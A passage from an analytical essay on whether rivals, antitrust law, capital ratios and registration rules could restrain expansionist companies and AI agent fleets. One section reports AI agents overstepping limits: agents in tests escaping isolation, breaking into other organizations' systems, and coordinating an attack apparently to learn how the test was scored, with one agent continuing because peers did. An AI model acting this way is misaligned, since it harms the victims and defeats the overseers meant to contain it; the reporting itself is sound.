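Countries are a closer comparison, because they can grow by taking over their rivals. According to balance-of-power theory, no country comes to dominate the rest, because the others ally against any country that threatens to. If the same were true of companies, rivals would join forces to contain a company that was set on expanding.

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory mainly from modern European history. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) tested it against eight other cases, including the ancient Middle East, China, India and Rome. They report that domination was the outcome "over and over again". In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) likewise found no general tendency toward balance in more than 2,000 years of international politics.

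Some countries have resisted domination, and several European powers failed to dominate the continent. The political scientist Daniel Nexon, in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory but might be consistent with a weak one. In a weak version, the threat of domination gives countries a reason to resist but does not guarantee that they will succeed.

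Kaufman and colleagues discuss several reasons why resistance fails, most of which would apply to companies. One is free-riding. Suppose it costs $50 million to win a lawsuit against an expansionist, and a win would save each of its ten competitors $20 million. Together they would gain $150 million after costs, but a company that sued alone would lose $30 million, so each prefers to wait for another to sue. A competitor large enough to gain from suing alone might be an expansionist too.

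Some countries join a rising power for a share of the gains, and the rising power can encourage this by buying off members of an opposing alliance one at a time. Similarly, a company that rents computing power to an expansionist AI agent may earn more from the agent's growth than it would from a balanced market.

Countries also recognize the threat too late, particularly when several rivals are ambitious at once, and containing one may only help another expand. Suppose an expansionist's wealth grows at 30% a year and its competitors' at 10%, and they can restrain it only while it has less than half of their combined wealth. By the compounding formula, they have nine years to act if they recognize the threat when the expansionist holds 10% of all resources, but less than two and a half if they wait until it holds 25%.

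Domination is also more likely when conquerors can turn what they take into further strength. Ancient empires often lacked officials to govern distant provinces. A company that can install copies of its own AI managers in every business it buys may not have this problem. But new powers from the edges of Europe, such as Russia and later the United States, repeatedly helped restore the balance of power there. New AI companies could do the same if they can still get computing power and customers.

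These are military conquests, but companies usually compete under laws that stop them from seizing each other's property. The comparison is therefore more useful for judging whether competitors will cooperate in time than for predicting that one of them will win.

### The response to runaway agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

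Chassang argues that ideas spread among these agents much as constitutions spread among his farms. One agent passed its mistaken theory of the scoring to another, which then organized hundreds more, though the reports do not suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves. Another agent recognized that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing it. A different agent called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Refusing to help penalizes the others only if they need the help, and hundreds of agents were willing to give it.

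The main response came from the developer, OpenAI, which paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Later that month it paused training again, along with other uses of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, linked the second pause to an agent in a training run, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

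Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. The company halted some evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

Shelving a model penalizes a whole lineage, because it stops every copy that customers would have used, but the owner can train a successor. Two weeks without growth would leave a company growing 30% a year about 1% smaller than it would have been, far less than the 15% annual loss needed to cancel its advantage over rivals growing at 10%. Losing a major release could shrink it much more, though OpenAI's investors do not seem to have expected a disaster. In late September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

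These pauses followed evidence that agents had entered systems without permission, or might do so. They were not mainly penalties for expansion, and a company that doubled its data centers or bought its competitors would not have triggered them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not clearly expansionist either, since they seem to have been pursuing a good score rather than lasting control of resources.

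If penalties depend on exposure, developers that look hard for misconduct and report it may suffer more than those that don't. Heavy penalties could then favor concealment, as Lo and Zhao found when evaluation is imperfect. Anthropic's share price rose when it announced its six-week delay, which is slight evidence against this.

A dispute over the coding company Cursor came closer to a penalty for expansion. SpaceX, which competes with OpenAI in developing AI models, had just bought Cursor. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor. Chassang studied this kind of refusal to trade, but OpenAI was itself growing fast.

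In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that developers let in outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators regardless of what others did, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Evaluators make misconduct easier to detect, but only the agreement on pace would limit growth directly. No company offered to slow down alone. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

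## Antitrust, licensing and capital rules

Governments can impose limits that no company would accept on its own. But most existing laws punish particular methods of growth rather than growth itself. A delivery company can legally spend all its profit on more vans for fifty years, but it can't burn down a competitor's warehouse. The law can therefore cancel an expansionist's advantage either by banning the methods that advantage depends on or by making growth itself slower or more expensive.

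### Monopoly through a better product

The Sherman Act, the main American statute on monopolies, makes it an offense to monopolize a trade but not to have a monopoly. Under the Supreme Court's test in *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), a company breaks the law if it has monopoly power and willfully gained or kept it, rather than growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

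Grinnell controlled three alarm companies with 87% of the national market for insurer-approved alarm stations. The companies had divided up territories, and two of them had bought 30 others. The largest, ADT, had cut prices where it faced competition and raised them where it had none. The Court upheld an order for Grinnell to sell its stakes and held that ADT should give up some of its business too. It would have been legal for the companies to reach 87% by spending their profits on better alarms.

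An expansionist can lawfully end up with a whole market. Antitrust law slows it only if its fastest way to grow is illegal. Suppose exclusive contracts raise a company's growth from 20% to 30% a year while its rivals grow at 10%. If courts stopped the contracts immediately, the company would take 53 years instead of 27.5 to go from 1% of all resources to half.

### Additional duties in Europe

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) likewise accept that a company may become dominant on its merits. But a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition, so it may have to avoid tactics that a smaller rival can use. Dominance is likely above a 50% market share and unlikely below 40%, according to Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abuse Of Dominance*.

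Article 102 also prohibits dominant companies from charging excessive prices, while US law generally allows a company with a lawful monopoly to charge them. The prohibition could slow growth directly, because a lower price leaves less profit to reinvest. But regulators rarely bring such cases, because a fair price is hard to determine.

Merger control lets regulators block an acquisition before it happens, but it doesn't apply when a company grows by building its own warehouses. Regulators may also fail to foresee which acquisitions will matter. Google bought the advertising business DoubleClick in 2008 and another company, Admeld, in 2011. According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, regulators had cleared the acquisitions that helped Google build its position in advertising technology, where a court later found two illegal monopolies.

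The European Union's Digital Markets Act comes closest to regulating size. It applies to "gatekeepers", platforms that exceed thresholds for users and for revenue or market value. The Commission doesn't have to prove that each prohibited practice caused harm. For example, gatekeepers may not rank their own products above a rival's. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that in July 2026 the Commission issued a binding decision on sharing Google's search data with competitors, which can include chatbots that search the web. Such rules make it easier for customers to leave a gatekeeper, but a gatekeeper that follows them can keep growing.

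### What happened to Google

The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that the company had kept its monopoly illegally through contracts with device makers such as Apple. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some search data and stop making exclusive deals, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser, according to Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*.

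The order took effect in February 2026. By May, Google had not had to share any data, because nobody had settled the details (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). In its appeal, Google relies on the exemption in the Grinnell test, arguing that it won "fair and square" by innovating, investing and working harder. The government has appealed too. The court will hear the arguments in January (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

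A second case concerned the tools that websites use to sell advertising space. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally acquired and maintained two monopolies. In September 2026 she refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange, AdX. She instead ordered it to stop tying its products together, to let competing software connect to them, and to let publishers move their data elsewhere. A monitor will check compliance for six years.

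American judges now order a breakup only if there is a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Judge Brinkema found that lawful causes, including sustained investment, had contributed substantially to Google's position. This reasoning favors expansionists, because the more a company has grown by reinvesting, the harder it is to attribute its size to illegal conduct.

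Brinkema's order could still reduce Google's profits. National Law Review reports an expert's estimate that ending one set of pricing rules would lower AdX's fee from 20% of each sale to about 16.6%. If running the exchange cost Google 10% of each sale, its profit per sale would fall by about a third. The plaintiffs also asked her to make Google pay half of its net revenue from the two products into an escrow fund. Of all their proposals, this would have slowed growth most directly, but she rejected it because she saw no connection between it and the violations she had found.

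In the search case, several states are asking the appeals court to stop Google from paying to be the default search engine on phones. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their warning that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". They object that a company allowed to keep its illegal gains can lawfully reinvest them to increase its profits further.

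Outlook Business' *Google Wins US Ad Tech Antitrust Case, Avoids Forced AdX Sale* reports that Brinkema's ruling was the third in a row in which an American judge refused to make a large technology company sell part of its business. Two of the rulings concerned Google and one concerned Meta. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) argues that the two Google rulings together change very little for the company's monopolies. Mehta, however, cited growing competition from companies such as OpenAI as a reason not to force a sale. New competitors may well do more than courts to limit an old monopoly, but those that grow fast enough to do so could be expansionists themselves.

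### A thousand small agents with one model

Antitrust law targets large companies or agreements between companies. Suppose a thousand hotels, each with 0.1% of the market, use copies of the same AI pricing agent. If one person owned all the hotels, a court could add up their market shares, as the Supreme Court did with Grinnell's alarm companies. If the hotels have different owners, none has monopoly power, and the copies could all raise prices without any agreement because they reason in the same way.

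Recent cases show which uses of shared pricing software courts might find illegal. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through a shared program. An appeals court revived the suit in July 2026. The plaintiffs alleged that each hotel gave the program private data, knew that its competitors did the same, and largely followed the program's advice. A year earlier, another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas. The Justice Department's proposed settlement with a landlord that used the rent-setting software RealPage would bar the landlord from using algorithms that rely on competitors' sensitive data. Copies of one model that used only public data would be much harder to challenge on these grounds.

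The European legal concept of "collective dominance" fits such agents better. Under it, independent companies that act together in economic terms can have the duties of a single dominant company. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* notes that the Commission has rarely enforced this against companies that coordinate without an agreement but thinks enforcement may be warranted in some situations, such as coordination through algorithms. Even then, the Commission would have to show that the agents had coordinated, and a thousand agents that merely reinvested their profits would not have done so.

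Antitrust law can also hinder restraint. In September 2026, AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, citing Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing". The court has not yet decided whether any such agreement existed or was illegal. Chassang's enforcer farms could face a similar problem if they were companies. Each could usually refuse on its own to trade with an expansionist, but a joint refusal could be an illegal boycott.

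### How capital ratios limit growth

Bank regulation does limit growth directly, although its main purpose is to prevent failures. A bank funds its loans partly with its owners' money, called equity, and mostly with money it has borrowed, including deposits. A capital ratio is the minimum equity it must have relative to its assets. If a bank may not borrow its way past the minimum and doesn't sell new shares, it can expand only as fast as its retained profits add to its equity:

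growth rate = return on assets × reinvestment rate / required equity ratio

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, earns 1% a year on them and must have equity equal to at least 5% of them. If it starts with the minimum $5 billion of equity and keeps its whole $1 billion profit, it ends the year with $6 billion, enough to support $120 billion in assets, so it can grow by 20%. If the requirement is 10%, it starts with $10 billion and ends with $11 billion, enough for $110 billion in assets, so it can grow by only 10%.

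| Required equity | Growth if the bank keeps all its profit | Growth if it pays out half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 8.5% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |

The effect is a little weaker in practice. A bank with more equity borrows less, so it pays less interest. If it saved 4% on the extra $5 billion, its profit would be $1.2 billion and it could grow by 12%. It could also sell shares to investors, which may be easier for a bank that promises fast growth.

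A capital ratio that applies equally to all banks slows both satiable and expansionist ones. Doubling the ratio lowers the expansionist bank's annual growth from 20% to 10%, and lowers that of a satiable bank that pays out half its profit from 10% to 5%. The expansionist bank still grows from 1% of all resources to half, but it takes about 99 years instead of 53.

The ratio could even make a reckless expansionist richer in the long run, by stopping it from staking more than the Kelly rule recommends.

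### A surcharge that rises with size

The largest banks face an additional capital requirement. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores banks on their size, complexity, cross-border business, links to other financial companies and how hard it would be to replace their services. Banks with high scores must have extra equity equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. The reasoning is that the failure of a very large bank harms many people who never did business with it.

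Suppose, ignoring risk weights, that banks earn 1% a year on their assets. Small banks need 5% equity and pay out half their profit, so they grow at 10% a year. An expansionist bank that keeps all its profit grows at 20% while it is small. With the full surcharge of 3.5 percentage points, it needs 8.5% equity and its growth falls to 11.8%. Its size relative to the small banks would then double about every 44 years instead of every eight. A surcharge of five points would remove its growth advantage. Moving into a higher band also uses up profit, since adding one point of equity on existing assets takes a full year's earnings.

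Nothing similar exists for AI agents, but a government could require owners to lock up a deposit for every agent they run. The owner of the delivery company described earlier spends $10,000 on each monthly task and gains $200, so her fleet grows by 2% a month. If she had to deposit another $10,000 for each running agent, every new agent would tie up $20,000 and the fleet would grow by 1% a month. If the deposit rose to $30,000 for each agent beyond the first 10,000, the fleet would grow by about 0.5% a month above that size, or 6% a year.

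The deposit could also pay for harm the agents cause, as a bank's equity absorbs its losses. But counting agents works poorly, because an owner could replace ten agents with one that runs ten times as fast. Computing power is harder to disguise, though a fixed allowance would permit more work as technology improved. If the amount of work the same computing power could do doubled every year, an owner at the limit could still double her output annually.

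A charge on size would also apply to large fleets that threaten nobody, such as a hundred thousand satiable agents that run hospital pumps. A government could exempt them, but every exemption would give expansionists a reason to claim that their own agents qualify.

### Whether an AI can own a company

American law doesn't recognize an AI system as a legal person, so it cannot own property or open a bank account in its own name, and whatever it earns belongs to somebody else. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 adopted laws that explicitly rule out legal personhood for AI. An Ohio lawmaker's 2025 bill would bar AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, as Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, corporate directors must already be human.

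The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that software could get most of the benefits of legal personhood through a limited liability company. In his scheme, a person sets up the company and signs an operating agreement that requires it to do whatever a particular program decides. She transfers money to the company and then resigns as its only member, or owner, which leaves it with no human owner. The company can still own property and make contracts, and the agreement still binds it to follow the program's decisions.

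Many states dissolve a company that goes without members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern suggested that two such companies could own each other, so that each would have a member. A court might refuse to honor the arrangement, and legislators could prevent it by requiring every company to have a human somewhere in its chain of ownership.

Denying AI systems personhood does little to restrain an owner with an open-ended goal, because she can legally own whatever her agents earn. It matters more after she dies or loses interest, because a company with no human members would have no heirs who might neglect the goal. It also matters when an AI system causes harm. According to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), people in California who develop, modify or use an AI system can no longer defend themselves in court by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously. But the person who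 set up Bayern's company might be hard to find or sue, and its victims might be able to recover only what the company owned.

Software can control money without legally owning it. The self-copying server program held Bitcoin itself, and laws about bank accounts don't stop software like that, although companies that rent out servers could refuse to deal with it.

### Registration and duties that begin at a certain size

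Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that individual instances of AI systems carry identifiers, which could show other parties what they are dealing with and help trace incidents. The law professor Gillian Hadfield has argued for registering agents, much as companies must register before they do business. Registration could give inspectors the total they would need to enforce a deposit or spending limit on a whole fleet, though it would not slow an expansionist agent by itself.

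Existing laws register or regulate developers, not agents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require developers of the most powerful models to publish plans for preventing catastrophes. Their main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, which was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's signature in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers of models above it normally have to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

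Another European law, the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society and pay for a yearly outside audit. In 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under these rules, the first chatbot to be included. Its search service had about 159 million monthly users. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

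These laws all require a company that crosses the threshold to write plans, run tests or hire auditors, but let it keep growing once it has complied. They could slow an expansionist that grows fastest by taking dangerous shortcuts, but would hardly affect one that grows safely.

The training thresholds also miss some large fleets. After ten years, the owner of the delivery company would take in about $1.3 billion a year from 10,800 agents. But if she rented their model, the American laws described above would not cover her, because she had not trained it.

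### Splitting up and moving abroad

An owner facing a surcharge on 10,000 agents could try to avoid it by dividing them among ten companies with 1,000 each. Splitting a human business this way usually requires ten management teams and ten sets of offices, but copies of one AI manager could run all ten companies. Regulators could respond by counting everything under common control together. California's revenue threshold includes a developer's affiliates, and the Digital Markets Act forbids companies to divide up their services to avoid its thresholds.

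These rules work only if regulators can tell who controls what. An owner could hide behind relatives, foreign companies or companies of the kind Bayern describes. Courts may also resist broad bans on evasion. In the advertising case, Brinkema rejected a provision meant to stop Google from evading her order, because she found it too vague.

Moving abroad helps less if a company still needs customers at home. OpenAI is American but has to follow European rules to serve Europeans, and Brinkema's order applies to Google worldwide. A small business can avoid a strict country, but giving up a large market is costly for a company that wants unlimited growth. The exception is an expansionist whose agents trade mainly with other machines or in financial markets open to anyone.

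A small haven could eventually matter a great deal. Suppose countries with 99% of the world's resources use a surcharge to hold growth to 10% a year, while agents in the remaining country grow at 30%. That country would have half of all resources after 27.5 years, but only if it could get enough chips, energy and customers. Most of these would initially be in the countries with the surcharge, which could slow the haven's growth by restricting trade. International standards like Basel's would leave fewer havens to restrict.

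### Slow cases and political influence

Google's search case will be more than six years old when the appeals court hears it. Suppose an expansionist has 10% of all resources when a government sues it, and grows at 30% a year while everybody else grows at 10%. By the time an appeals court heard its case, it would have 24%. European enforcement can be even slower. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* describes a case about restrictions that Google placed on websites from 2006 to 2016. The Commission fined Google €1.49 billion in 2019, a little over 1% of its yearly revenue at the time. A court annulled the fine in 2024, and in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended overturning the annulment.

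Rules that apply before anyone proves harm avoid much of this delay. A bank has to meet its capital ratio at all times, and OpenAI had four months to bring ChatGPT into line with its new duties. But detailed rules can take years to put into practice. Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, reports that in November 2026 a technical committee was still advising the judge in the search case on whether AI companies could receive Google's results.

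Political influence is a bigger problem for charges on size, because the companies that would pay the most also have the most to spend on opposing them. If every company spent 0.1% of its assets on lobbying, one with $100 million would spend $100,000 and one with $10 billion would spend $10 million. A surcharge that cost the larger company $200 million a year would also give it a reason to spend far more than 0.1% on getting the surcharge removed.

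AI companies' allies already try to influence elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in 2025 that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold federal funds from states that passed them.

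The pressure does not seem to have stopped states from passing AI laws. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new ones by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Only 29 states had passed any, down from 39, and more of the laws dealt with subjects Trump had exempted, such as child safety. He found no simple pattern in which states held back, so the pressure may not have caused the decline. Still, these findings are not encouraging for a charge on computing power, which would cost AI companies much more than a child-safety rule.

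### Rules that protect large companies

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, especially when it keeps new competitors out. Heavy rules could therefore strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. Suppose a yearly safety audit costs $5 million regardless of company size, and two companies each earn a 20% return on assets before paying for it. The return would fall to 19.95% for a company with $10 billion in assets and to 10% for one with $50 million. If both reinvested everything, the larger company would grow faster because of the audit.

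A hard-to-get license could do more harm. If it kept new competitors out, a company charging $110 for a service that costs $100 to provide might be able to raise its price to $120. If its customers stayed, its profit would double and it could grow twice as fast.

Stigler's argument is weaker against a surcharge that rises with size, since that costs large companies more in proportion as well as in total. It is also weaker when small companies are exempt, as those with less than $500 million in revenue are in California and New York. But if crossing the threshold brings a fixed cost, such as an audit, the effect depends on a company's plans. A satiable company with $490 million in revenue has a good reason to stop there, while an expansionist has a reason to grow past the threshold as fast as it can, because the audit will cost it a smaller share of its revenue every year.
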